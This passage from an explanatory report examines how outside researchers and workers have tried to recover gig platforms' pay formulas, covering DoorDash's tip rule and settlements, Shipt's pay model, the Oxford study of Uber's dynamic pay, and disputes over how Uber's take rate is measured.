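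The formula assumes independent offers, but 50 offers to one driver are not independent. If Ben's account is in a low-paying company experiment, all 50 will be low. Suppose lasting differences between accounts make up just 10% of the variation. Fifty offers to one driver then carry about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, so matching 251 independent offers requires about 30 drivers in each group. With that many drivers, a randomly assigned company experiment would probably affect both groups about equally. A test with seven drivers can show that accounts get different offers, but it is unlikely to show why.

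### Rules, risks and waiting customers

Recruiting 60 drivers is difficult partly because the companies' terms discourage it. When the 2015 researchers tried to sign up as drivers, Uber required them to agree not to collect data from the driver app. They refused and studied the passenger app instead. Chen and colleagues also say Uber's terms of service prevent them from publishing the audit's data, so they share portions with researchers at well-known institutions on request.

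Researchers can't easily avoid these problems by using fake drivers, as they used fake passengers in 2015. Uber verifies new drivers' identities, periodically asks for a selfie to confirm them, and looks for fake accounts and phones that report a false location. A test therefore needs real drivers, who could lose their accounts and their income if Uber decides they broke its rules. Removing their names from the data may not protect them, given how quickly Uber identified the Consumer Reports volunteers. Publishing less detail would make the drivers harder to identify, but it would also make the results harder for others to check.

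These tests can also inconvenience customers and other drivers. The 2015 team never requested a ride, and it left Lyft out of the study because Lyft showed its surge prices only after a request. A test of driver offers can't avoid requests, because drivers get an offer only when someone requests a ride. If seven drivers at a table each let a stranger's request sit for ten seconds before it moves on, that person waits an extra 70 seconds. Researchers can use cooperating passengers instead of strangers, but those passengers' requests may reach drivers outside the test. Uber says the Consumer Reports riders in Portland kept requesting trips until they matched with a driver from the test group. Any other driver they matched with first could have set off before the rider canceled. Researchers can reduce the harm by working when many drivers are idle and by paying for canceled trips. Uber's own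 engineers could avoid it by running one trip through the pay software with two drivers' records.

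## Working out delivery pay formulas from pay slips

Pay slips are much easier to collect than simultaneous offers, and a few are enough to recover a simple formula. Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to publish its pay formula for shoppers, the workers who pick out and deliver the groceries. Even if it hadn't, anyone who guessed that pay depended on the value of the order could have worked out the rest. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) lists a few real orders from 2020. One for $170.03 paid the shopper $17.75, and one for $68.09 paid $10.11. The larger order was worth $101.94 more and paid $7.64 more, which is 7.5 cents per extra dollar. Subtracting 7.5% of $68.09 from $10.11 leaves $5, so the formula would be $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value.

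A straight line can be drawn through any two orders, so testing the formula requires a third. For an order of $115.39, the formula predicts $13.65, which the shopper received. For an order of $187.55, it predicts $19.07, but the shopper received $14.00, after Shipt had begun to replace the formula.

### DoorDash and the customer's tip

DoorDash's old pay model was nearly as simple. It guaranteed couriers a minimum amount for each delivery, which they saw before accepting. *Order Chicago v Doordash* (2022), a federal court order, summarizes the city's allegation that DoorDash paid tips on top of the guarantee until July 2017 and then counted them toward it until September 2019.

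The exact rule was on DoorDash's own help page, which two customers quoted when they sued the company in Peter and Theiss's *Class Action Complaint* (2019). A courier always got at least $1 from DoorDash plus the tip. If that came to less than the guarantee, DoorDash made up the difference. With G for the guarantee and T for the tip, the courier's total pay was

max(G, T + 1),

and DoorDash's part of it was max(G − T, 1). For a delivery with a $7 guarantee, this gives:

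| Customer's tip | DoorDash pays | Courier receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7 | $7 |
| $3 | $4 | $7 |
| $8 | $1 | $9 |

The courier's total stays at $7 until the tip reaches $6, then rises dollar for dollar with the tip. Prosecutors in Illinois and New York described the same rule. The Illinois Attorney General said DoorDash could contribute as little as $1. In New York's example, reported in Insurance Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025), DoorDash paid $7 toward a $10 guarantee when the customer tipped $3.

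Couriers could detect this from a single delivery because the app showed them the tip and DoorDash's contribution separately afterward. In July 2019, Andy Newman, a New York Times reporter who had worked as a courier for a few days, described a first DoorDash order with a guarantee of $6.85. The customer tipped $3 and DoorDash paid $3.85, so Newman received $6.85. If the tip had been added to the guarantee, Newman would have received $9.85. To find the $1 minimum, Newman would have needed another order with a tip large enough to push total pay above the guarantee. Such orders were uncommon in Washington, where an investigation found that workers got the same pay in nearly all cases whatever the tip, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Sues DoorDash For Deceiving District Consumers*.

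Fitting a straight line can give the wrong answer even for a formula this simple. Couriers gained nothing from each extra dollar of tip below $6 and the whole dollar above it, but a line through the three deliveries in the table puts the gain at about 27 cents per extra dollar at every tip level. Plotting pay against tips makes the bend easy to see.

Whether couriers lost money when DoorDash started counting tips toward guaranteed pay depends on how much it raised its guarantees at the same time. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said the company had meant to compensate couriers when a customer left no tip. Suppose half of customers tip nothing, half tip $6, and DoorDash spends an average of $4 per delivery. If it pays a flat $4 plus tips, couriers get $4 or $10, an average of $7. If it guarantees $7 and counts tips toward that amount, DoorDash pays $7 when there is no tip and $1 when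 there is, and couriers get $7 every time. Their average pay is the same under the guarantee, with less risk.

Customers had a stronger complaint, because tipping $6 instead of nothing on a $7 delivery saved DoorDash $6 and gave the courier nothing extra. New York's attorney general, quoted by Courthouse News, said customers saw a message at checkout that couriers would always receive 100% of the tip. DoorDash did pass on the full tip, but it cut its own payment by the same amount.

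The tip rule is consistent with a company trying to offer couriers a total high enough to get the order delivered, at the lowest cost to itself. The rule was the same for every courier, so it did not personalize pay, but the guaranteed amount could have been personalized. DoorDash said the guarantee depended on the delivery's estimated time and effort but gave no formula, and the tip rule doesn't explain why a particular guarantee was set at $7.

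### Four settlements

In September 2019, DoorDash changed its pay model to base pay of $2 to $10 plus all tips, Restaurant Dive reported. The legal cases about the old model took another six years.

Washington settled first, in 2020, for $2.5 million, of which $1.5 million went to workers. Illinois settled in November 2024 for $11.25 million, with relief for more than 79,000 workers. New York announced a $16.75 million settlement in February 2025, and the attorney general's office estimated that more than 63,000 workers could be paid. If 63,000 workers shared the full amount, they would average about $266 each.

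Chicago's settlement of November 2025 was larger, at $18 million, but only $500,000 of it goes to drivers over the tip practice, according to CBS News. Most of the rest is for restaurants, customer credits and the city's costs, because the city had also sued over other practices, such as listing restaurants without their consent.

DoorDash did not admit to breaking the law in the New York settlement, and a company spokesperson told Axios that the Chicago settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing either (*DoorDash settles lawsuit with Chicago for $18 million*, 2025). Neither settlement is a court finding. But there was little doubt about how the formula worked, since DoorDash had published it. The dispute was mainly about whether DoorDash had misled customers.

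Two of the settlements also restrict how DoorDash may pay couriers now. The Washington, D.C., settlement bars tips from having "any effect" on base pay, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Reaches $2.5 Million Agreement with DoorDash*. The Illinois settlement bars DoorDash from using tips as a factor when it calculates its contribution to courier pay, according to the state's attorney general.

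The Illinois and Washington requirements could turn out to differ. Suppose a platform starts base pay at $3 and raises it each time a courier refuses the order, and couriers refuse anything below $9 in total. Base pay ends up at $9 for an order with no tip, $5 with a $4 tip and $3 with an $8 tip, so couriers get $9, $9 and $11. This is the old DoorDash pattern with different numbers, even though the software doesn't use the tip to set base pay. It would seem to meet the Illinois requirement but not the Washington one.

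It is hard to tell from ordinary pay slips whether a tip itself affects base pay, because large tips often come with large orders, which may take more work. A better test would have two cooperating customers place the same order from the same restaurant to the same building, one with a tip and one without, and swap roles the next time. Researchers would compare the two orders' base pay, both in the first offer to a courier and in the final payment. A difference in the first offer would suggest that the tip itself affects base pay, while a difference that appears only after couriers refuse offers would point to their choices.

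### The Shipt Calculator

Shipt's new pay model, which workers called V2, was much harder to work out. Shipt began testing it in early 2020 and had moved almost all its shoppers to it by October. The company told Gizmodo (*Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*) that the model considered factors like drive time, peak shopping windows and the number of products, but it did not publish a formula. Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote in a September 2020 letter to Shipt that the app showed an estimated pay range for each order and guaranteed only the lower end. The letter also passed on workers' complaints that their earnings had dropped by as much as 30%.

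Shoppers could see their past orders in the app but couldn't export them. Organizers began asking shoppers for screenshots and copying each order into a spreadsheet by hand. This took hours because many shoppers had hundreds of orders. Coworker.org, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, then brought in Dana Calacci, an MIT doctoral student, who built the Shipt Calculator with the organizers.

Shoppers used the Calculator by texting screenshots of their pay history to a phone number. Software read the images and recorded each order's value, pay, tip and delivery date. After at least ten orders, a shopper could text "PAY" to get her average pay, the number of her orders Shipt had paid under the new model, and what she would have earned under the old one. The organizers preferred texting to a website because many shoppers had no computer. The Calculator also gave shoppers an immediate reason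 to take part.

The app did not show which pay model Shipt had used for an order, so the researchers calculated what the old formula would have paid and compared that with the actual pay. They labeled the order V1 if the amounts matched and V2 if they didn't. For each V2 order, the difference was the shopper's gain or loss from the change. The shopper on the $187.55 order earned $5.07 less than the old formula would have paid.

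This is much better than comparing average pay before and after the switch, which would mix the effect of the new model with changes in what customers were buying during the pandemic. But an order that the software misread would not match the old formula either, so the researchers would label it V2 and might count the error as a pay cut. The software sometimes dropped a digit, turning $16 into $6. To catch such mistakes, the researchers kept only orders where base pay and tip added up to the total on the screenshot. They also removed very large orders and shoppers with fewer than ten orders. These filters left 5,271 of the 5,684 orders (2,152 V1 and 3,119 V2) and 140 of the 201 shoppers.

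### Who lost pay

The new model paid an average of 57 cents more per order than the old formula would have. But 41% of the shoppers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (Coworker.org, 2020), an earlier analysis of 213 shoppers, also found that 41% earned less, losing an average of 11% per order.

Shipt's fullest reply is in The Verge's *Some Shipt workers report seeing lower pay under new effort-based model* (2020). Spokesperson Molly Snyder said the report did not accurately represent how the company paid its more than 200,000 shoppers. She said they earned an average of more than $21 per order, including promotions and tips, and that this had not changed under the new model.

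The objection about the sample is fair, because organizers who opposed the new model recruited the shoppers, and people who had lost money had more reason to join. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 41%. However, the volunteers don't seem to have been paid unusually badly. Their V2 orders averaged $13.58 in pay and $10.48 in tips, or about $24 in total, which is somewhat above Shipt's own figure.

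Snyder's figure for average pay is consistent with the main finding. If 41 shoppers each lose $1 an order and 59 each gain about 69 cents, the average stays the same. Shipt had the records to answer the report directly by calculating what share of all its shoppers had lost pay.

Coworker.org also warned that pay was getting worse, because 60% of shoppers earned less in the week of October 7 than they would have under the old formula. It speculated that Shipt might be adjusting the algorithm to lower pay. One week is limited evidence, though, and a change in what customers bought could also explain the result. The old formula paid more for expensive orders, so when customers buy more expensive items, more shoppers earn less than they would have under it, even if the new algorithm hasn't changed.

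The researchers made a rougher estimate of hourly pay and found that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. They measured a shift from the first delivery of the day to the last. This understates hourly pay by counting breaks and time on other apps as work, but overstates it by leaving out the work before the first delivery. The estimate also ignores the cost of the car.

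### Does a consistent loss mean personalized pay?

The shoppers who lost money tended to lose it week after week. Coworker.org argues in its report that the losses did not appear to be random, because if Shipt's software were simply bad at estimating effort, its errors would be spread evenly across shoppers.

That is right about random errors, but a formula that is the same for everyone can also leave some workers consistently worse off. Take two orders worth $100 each, one with 35 items and one with three. The old formula paid $12.50 for both. Suppose the new one pays $8 plus 20 cents an item, so the first order pays $15 and the second $8.60. A shopper whose local customers mostly buy a few expensive things will earn less every week than she did under the old formula, even if Shipt knows nothing about her. Shipt openly intended to move pay from expensive orders to those that take more work.

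The Calculator did not record the number of items or the drive time, so its data can't distinguish this explanation from personalized pay. Calacci and Pentland found no relationship between a shopper's gain or loss and the state she worked in, and they acknowledge that their design limits what they can infer about why some shoppers lost.

Shipt's staggered rollout of the model complicates comparisons further. Some shoppers were on it by February, while others were still on the old formula in mid-October, and the researchers found no pattern in the timing. Some shoppers were paid under a mix of the two. Two shoppers comparing pay that summer could have seen different amounts for very similar orders because Shipt had switched one of them earlier.

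### When the law sets a minimum

Minimum-pay laws for delivery can make a platform's formula harder to work out. New York City began enforcing an hourly minimum for restaurant delivery workers in December 2023, and DoorDash and Uber Eats responded by moving the tip prompt in the city to after checkout. Couriers then had to guess the tip when deciding whether to take an order. A courier who accepted a low offer might have been counting on a tip that never came, so acceptance became weaker evidence of a low reservation wage.

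An hourly minimum can also let a platform change what each order pays without changing what a courier earns. Suppose the minimum is $20 an hour and a courier works ten hours, delivering 20 orders at $6 each. The orders pay $120, and the platform adds $80 at the end of the week. If it cuts each order to $4, the orders pay $80 and it adds $120. The courier gets $200 both times because the platform makes up the difference to a fixed total, just as a DoorDash courier once got $7 with or without a $3 tip. Someone looking only at the slips for individual orders would wrongly report that the courier's pay had fallen by a third.

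Seattle's delivery law, which took effect in January 2024, instead sets minimum rates per minute and per mile. If a platform pays exactly that minimum, an analyst can recover only the city's formula from the pay slips, not the platform's own. Such a platform could personalize pay only by paying some couriers more than the minimum.

### Why a learned formula is harder to recover

The usual way to recover a pay formula is regression, which finds the input weights that best reproduce the recorded pay. Two orders were enough to recover Shipt's old formula because it had two unknowns and its only input, the value of the order, was on the screenshot.

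The same method fails on the new model. Besides the $187.55 order that paid $14.00, Calacci and Pentland print one for $317.30 that paid $25.52. A line through these two points sets pay at 8.9% of the order's value minus $2.65, which would make the pay for a $20 order negative. Order value alone therefore doesn't explain the pay. If shoppers had also recorded the number of items, the minutes worked and whether it was a peak hour, and if Shipt simply added a fixed amount for each, a few dozen orders would probably have been enough to work out the formula. The researchers did not try to reverse engineer the model.

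A model learned from data can make one input's effect on pay depend on other inputs, rather than adding up a separate amount for each. It might set higher pay for a long drive only on Friday evenings, and only from stores where orders tend to run late. With 300 inputs, there are 44,850 pairs that could interact, before counting combinations of three or more. The company may also retrain the model before outsiders have collected enough orders to study it. If Shipt had retrained weekly, the Calculator's 3,119 V2 orders, spread over 12 weeks, would have given about 260 for each version. With fewer orders than inputs, countless formulas would fit every order perfectly.

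With more data, outsiders could still predict pay quite well without knowing the formula. But pay for V2 orders had a standard deviation of $5.15, so even a regression that explained 95% of the variance would leave errors with a standard deviation of about $1.15. If the platform deducted $1 from a single order because of who the shopper was, errors of that size would be enough to conceal it.

The shoppers in the final data had about 38 orders each, and averaging over that many would reduce an error of $1.15 per order to an uncertainty of about 19 cents. A shopper whose pay was consistently $1 below the prediction would then stand out. But her pay might be lower because her store has short checkout lines, which Shipt's software could take into account and the regression could not. Comparing her with other shoppers at the same store would help rule that out. Her pay slips would still leave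 out the orders she refused, so they couldn't show whether her refusals had changed what Shipt offered her next.

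## Trip records gathered by drivers

British Uber drivers have pooled far more records than Shipt's shoppers did, because data protection law lets them demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, through a subject access request. Binns and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, used data from 258 drivers' requests to study more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They compared pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pay (the British name for upfront pay) in London in early 2023.

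### What Uber sent back

Worker Info Exchange, the drivers' data rights group, made the requests for drivers who had signed an affidavit. Uber typically answered each with 40 to 45 files. No trip number linked the passenger's fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by time. They checked their reading of the files with drivers, and they removed names before moving the data to Oxford's computers.

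In February 2022, when Uber began contracting directly with passengers, the field in the trip records that had held the passenger's fare began to hold something else. It held the fare again a year later, when Uber introduced dynamic pay. The study therefore has no take rates for the last year before dynamic pay, and compares take rates under dynamic pay with the earlier fixed 25% commission.

### Hourly pay and waiting

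The study measures pay per logged-in hour, which is how an employment tribunal defined working time, and per engaged hour, which is Uber's definition. The table shows average pay for the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation but before deducting fuel, insurance and other costs. The last row is derived from the other two.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
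| Pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per engaged hour | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of logged-in time spent engaged | 60% | 53% | |

Most of the fall came from longer waits. If drivers had still been busy 60% of the time, they would have earned about £21.54 per logged-in hour in the second year. Lower pay for engaged time therefore explains about 66p of the £3.14 drop, and longer waits explain the other £2.48.

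A pay algorithm that had learned to offer drivers less would mainly reduce pay per engaged hour. Waiting time depends instead on how many drivers are logged in and how many passengers want a ride. Uber influences both by deciding how many drivers to sign up and what to charge passengers, and it can do so without knowing the lowest pay a given driver would accept. Drivers at a workshop with the researchers blamed the waiting on a wave of new recruits, which one driver put at 10,000.

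In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Some of that waiting time may not have been idle, because a driver who leaves Uber's app on while working for a rival also appears to be waiting.

### Uber's share of the fare

Under dynamic pay, Uber's mean take rate stayed at 25%, but the median was 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports a rise in commission from about 25% to 29% without mentioning the mean. In response to press reports of cuts as high as 47%, Uber said that its cut was not that high over a whole week and that its take rate had been stable for years.

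Both accounts can be true, as five made-up trips show:

| Fare | Uber's take rate | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | −5% | −£0.40 |
| £10 | 22% | £2.20 |
| £15 | 29% | £4.35 |
| £20 | 35% | £7.00 |
| £30 | 44% | £13.20 |

Uber's mean take rate per trip is 25% and the median is 29%, but Uber kept £26.35 of the £83 that passengers paid in total, or 32%. The mean is lower because it gives an £8 trip and a £30 trip equal weight, and Uber tended to take a larger percentage of the more expensive trips.

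Binns and colleagues found that Uber takes a larger share of higher fares. They also calculate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was working rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 under dynamic pay. That comparison probably overstates the algorithm's effect, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and 2020, when the commission in these drivers' records was still 20%. The paper also does not mention adjusting the two amounts for inflation, which was high in the years between.

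### When the passenger pays more

Reuben Binns put the finding about higher fares more strongly in Oxford's announcement, saying that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute." The study's chart does not show this, because it groups trips by take rate instead of by fare. Suppose passengers pay either £16 or £20 for a 20-minute trip and drivers get either £10 or £12, with all four combinations equally common. Drivers' pay is then unrelated to the fare. But the trips with the highest take rate (50%) combine the £20 fare with £10 of pay, and those with the lowest (25%) combine the £16 fare with £12. A chart like the study's would make drivers seem to earn less when passengers pay more, but grouping the trips by fare would show that average pay is the same at both fares.

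The weaker claim, that Uber's share rises with the fare, still holds in this example and probably in the real data. A platform that makes every driver the same offer would produce this pattern too, though some critics read it as a sign that the algorithm pays each driver as little as that driver will accept.

Suppose the drivers near a passenger have reservation wages spread evenly from £6 to £12 for a 20-minute trip, and only what passengers will pay changes from hour to hour. If the platform makes every driver the same offer, its expected margin is largest when that offer is halfway between the lowest reservation wage and the fare, as in the earlier example of one offer to one driver. The offer is capped at £12 because every driver accepts at that level.

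| Passenger pays | Best common offer | Drivers accepting | Take rate | Take rate if the platform pays each driver's reservation wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | £9 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| £16 | £11 | 83% | 31% | 44% |
| £20 | £12 | 100% | 40% | 55% |
| £24 | £12 | 100% | 50% | 63% |

As the fare doubles, the take rate on the common offer rises from 25% to 50%, about the range the British drivers experienced. The platform raises its offer only while the extra acceptances earn it more than the increase costs, and it keeps every additional pound of fare above £18. The take rate climbs faster under full personalization, but an outsider who doesn't know the drivers' reservation wages can't tell from the data whether the offers are common or personalized.

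### Could drivers still predict their pay?

Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer judge what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained regression models on one year's trips, using more than 60 inputs such as distance, duration and time of day, and then used the models to predict pay in another year. They scored each model with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

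A model trained on 2022 data scored −54 when tested on 2023 data. The researchers conclude that dynamic pay made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful. Their table makes that doubtful. If the new way of setting pay were the cause, models trained on earlier years should also have predicted poorly, but one trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024.

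A score of −54 means that the typical error was more than seven times the normal spread in pay. No experienced driver would be that far off, so a change in the data is a more likely cause. For example, if the passenger's fare was one of the inputs, the model would have been trained on 2022 records in which that field meant something else.

Models trained and tested within the same year explained about as much of the variation in pay under dynamic pay (89% in 2024) as before it (86% in 2022). Drivers could therefore have relearned the pattern, as the paper acknowledges. The result is also weak evidence against large personal adjustments to pay, since the inputs the paper names describe the trip and not the driver. Small adjustments could still account for some of the unexplained 11%.

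### Winners and losers

For 114 drivers, the records cover the year before the change and the year after. Average pay per logged-in hour fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a bigger drop than the one for all drivers, but it is only 8%, compared with 14% for all drivers. The paper's description would make sense if the two pound figures are not adjusted for inflation. British retail prices were rising by about 10% a year, so the real fall would then be about 16%.

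The paper's evidence that dynamic pay increased inequality is that these groups of 93 and 21 drivers earned similar amounts before the change and their pay then diverged. But sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell would make the two groups' pay diverge even if Uber had changed nothing. A direct test would measure the spread of hourly pay among all 114 drivers in each year.

The drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers. If Uber were cutting offers to drivers who accept a lot, this group might have done worse. But accepting more trips also means less waiting, so hourly pay reflects both the shorter waits and any cut in offers.

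### Volunteers and a missing comparison group

The 258 drivers are a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and all had signed up with a group already in dispute with the company. Binns and colleagues note that such drivers may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. They also describe the sample as slightly young. The share under 40 was 58%, compared with 32% among London's licensed private hire drivers, although an earlier study with an Uber coauthor put it at 52% among Uber drivers.

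Volunteer bias is less of a problem for changes in pay than for levels, because a before-and-after comparison has volunteers in both periods. But the study used data requests that Uber answered between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pay arrived, when drivers whose earnings had just fallen had the most reason to join. The take rates should be more reliable. Uber no longer showed drivers the passenger's fare, so few of them could have known its take rate and volunteered because of it.

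The study's bigger weakness is that it has no comparison group, and the authors accept that it cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay on earnings, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed in the same years. Uber did not switch every British city to dynamic pay at once, so a study could in principle compare cities. If hourly pay fell by £3 in a city that had switched and by £2 in a similar one that hadn't, the estimated effect of dynamic pay would be a £1 fall. This comparison would need the exact date of each switch, which Uber has not published, and enough drivers outside London, where most of this sample worked.

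The Trades Union Congress (TUC) calls the study the most comprehensive British evidence on dynamic pay, which is a fair description. But the TUC also cites the study to support its claim that the system continually probes what workers will accept, a claim the researchers did not test.

### The estimates behind the lawsuit

The claim that Worker Info Exchange International filed against Uber in Amsterdam in 2026 includes an estimate of how much drivers lost because of dynamic pay. Oxera, an economics consultancy, produced the estimate for the group using British and Dutch driver data. According to Richardson, Oxera found that dynamic pay had cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. It estimated that real hourly pay fell by £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

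The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford study, but neither figure independently confirms the other. They cover different periods, and the same campaign group supplied the data for one and commissioned the other.

Real pay can also fall without an algorithm causing it. If Uber had kept its old rates per mile and minute unchanged, a driver earning £20 an hour would still have lost £3.33 an hour in purchasing power once prices had risen by 20%. Oxera's estimate therefore depends on what Oxera assumed drivers would have earned without dynamic pay, which Richardson's report does not explain.

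Innsworth Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, is funding the claim, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems*. Such funders normally take a share of any damages, so both the campaign group and its backer benefit from a high estimate. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations. Uber also commissioned HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025), on what drivers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland earn after costs, to inform debates over regulation.

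### One driver's log

The best-known American figures come from a single driver's 24,532 trips, which Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, analyzed for *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine* (2025). Uber's take rate on those trips rose from about 32% before upfront pay to more than 42% by late 2024. According to Columbia Business School's *Uber’s Algorithm and Driver Pay* (2025), Sherman argues that upfront pricing increased the company's profits at the expense of drivers' earnings.

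A log of 3,000 trips gives a precise average take rate for the driver who kept it. If take rates vary by about 15 percentage points from trip to trip, the average is accurate to within about half a point, so chance can't explain a rise of ten points. The log can also show when the driver's pay stopped following a formula based on time and distance.

One driver's trip record is a poor guide to what Uber keeps nationally, because it covers only one driver. If drivers' average take rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, one driver's average could be 10 points from the national figure, however many trips the driver had completed. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), by the American workers' rights group NELP, nevertheless gives the same 32% and 42% as Uber's take rate in general.

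The driver's habits may have changed as well. If Uber takes a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, a driver who starts doing more of them will see a higher average take rate even if Uber's pricing stays the same. Comparing trips of similar length, at similar hours and in the same area, would remove much of this effect.

Sherman followed up in June 2026 with nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. The drivers had requested their data from Uber and reached him through GigU, an app that analyzes earnings. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that the take rate had passed 50% in some cities, up from 20% or less about a decade earlier. The similar pattern in three cities makes it much less likely that the first driver's records were unusual. But the gap between fares and pay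 began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut driver payouts, and grew sharply after upfront pay arrived in 2022, so the upfront pay algorithm can't have caused the initial widening.

Uber had rejected Sherman's earlier estimates. In a January 2026 blog post, the company said it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. It also denied that it had become profitable by raising prices while taking a growing share, calling the claim "false".

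Sherman has also written that Uber now has to pay only "the minimum any driver will accept" for a trip (quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*). Records of completed trips can't show that. It could also be true without personalized pay, if Uber raised a low offer until a nearby driver accepted.

### FairFare in Colorado

Dana Calacci, who built the Shipt Calculator, later created FairFare with colleagues. The tool is part of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a project that helps workers investigate the software used to manage them. The team designed FairFare with a Colorado drivers' union that was pushing for a state pay transparency law.

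The union had hoped to investigate offers and bonuses. But drivers would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving, so the project settled on the take rate. The researchers first proposed having passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained.

*FairFare* instead collects data through Argyle, a company that retrieves pay records from accounts that workers link. After a driver signs in once, the tool downloads the full trip history and updates it every day. Two of the researchers checked the data by taking several rides, one as the driver and the other as the passenger, and Argyle's figures matched what both saw in Uber's app. The tool covered only Uber because Lyft's records on Argyle did not include the prices passengers paid.

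The Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's take rate averaged 30% over that period. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24% in 2024 and then began rising again. Uber's share of these drivers' fares was falling during part of the time when it was taking a growing share from Sherman's driver. The researchers could not date the switch to upfront pay in Colorado, so they did not try to measure its effect.

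The paper also concludes that Uber takes a larger share of surge and airport trips. This is true of the most common take rate, which was 39% for surge trips and 27% for others. But the average take rate was nearly the same for surge trips (31%) as for all trips (30%), and slightly lower for airport trips (29%). Passengers paid $5.93 more for a surge trip than for the average trip, while drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. However, more than $2 of the $5.93 does not appear in base pay, tips or Uber's fee. It may be surge pay that Uber recorded as a bonus, since FairFare leaves out bonuses.

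Before seeing their results, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares. The actual figure for those surveyed was 33%, still well above the 21% they considered fair. The gap between the guess and the result was awkward for the organizers, who wanted evidence of injustice. They found individual rides on which Uber took at least 80% of the fare more useful than the averages.

Colorado's law, passed in 2024, requires companies to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Two union officials told the researchers that the data had helped them in negotiations, where only company lobbyists had previously had numbers. The researchers could not trace any wording in the law to FairFare, and they caution that the officials may not have wanted to criticize a partner. One of the researchers also worked part-time for the union.

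By November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had contributed records of over 800,000 rides. Kala has since used Observatory data to test whether pay varies with a driver's past acceptances.

### Why take-rate figures disagree

Uber's 21% and Sherman's 50% may measure different things. Suppose a ride has a list price of $30 and the passenger pays $26 after a $4 discount. The driver gets $15, insurance costs $5, and taxes and outside fees come to $1, which leaves Uber with $5.

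| What counts as the platform's share | Calculation | Take rate |
|---|---|---|
| What is left after insurance, taxes and fees | $5 / $26 | 19% |
| Insurance as well, leaving taxes and fees out of the total | $10 / $25 | 40% |
| Everything except driver pay, measured against the list price | $15 / $30 | 50% |

The first calculation follows Uber's *Service fee, explained*, which describes the company's portion as what remains after insurance, taxes, other expenses and the driver's earnings. Binns and colleagues used something close to the third. They ignored discounts because they considered the full price Uber's real valuation of the trip, and they couldn't match outside fees to individual trips. The weekly take rates that Uber began showing British drivers around the start of 2025 subtract both discounts and outside fees.

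Even within a single data set, the platform's share depends on how it is calculated. In FairFare's data, the average ride cost the passenger $24.71 and the average platform fee was $7.44, or 30%. FairFare's formula subtracts tips from the price first, which would make the share 34%. Counting everything that did not go to the driver as base pay or tips raises it to 38%. FairFare also drops rides on which Uber lost money. In the example of five British trips, leaving out the loss-making one would raise the mean from 25% to 32.5%.

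The best definition of take rate depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much of a passenger's money reaches the driver should include insurance in the take rate. Someone asking whether Uber is widening its margin should subtract insurance, because Uber doesn't keep that money. If a take rate that includes insurance rises, the cause could be a larger margin, a larger insurance bill or both.

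Uber blames insurance for the recent increase in its share, according to Chemello (2026), in *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*. But *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*, from Gridwise, which makes an earnings app for drivers, reports that insurance expenses per trip fell by more than 5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In the year to the second quarter, Uber's average fee per trip rose by 14% to $5.30, while its median price rose by 10.3% to $18.01. Insurance may well explain some of the longer rise in Uber's share, but it is a poor explanation for the latest year's increase, since insurance expenses per trip fell.

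Gridwise also reports that average gross pay per trip reached a record $15.78 in the same quarter, so dollar amounts can give a different impression from percentages. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a Drivers Union report based on tax records for 1.4 million trips, emphasizes that Uber's average cut has grown sharply from $4.69 a trip in 2019. Higher fares account for part of any such increase, since a platform that always keeps 25% makes $5 on a $20 trip and $7.50 on a $30 one.

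## Testing whether pay follows a driver's past acceptances

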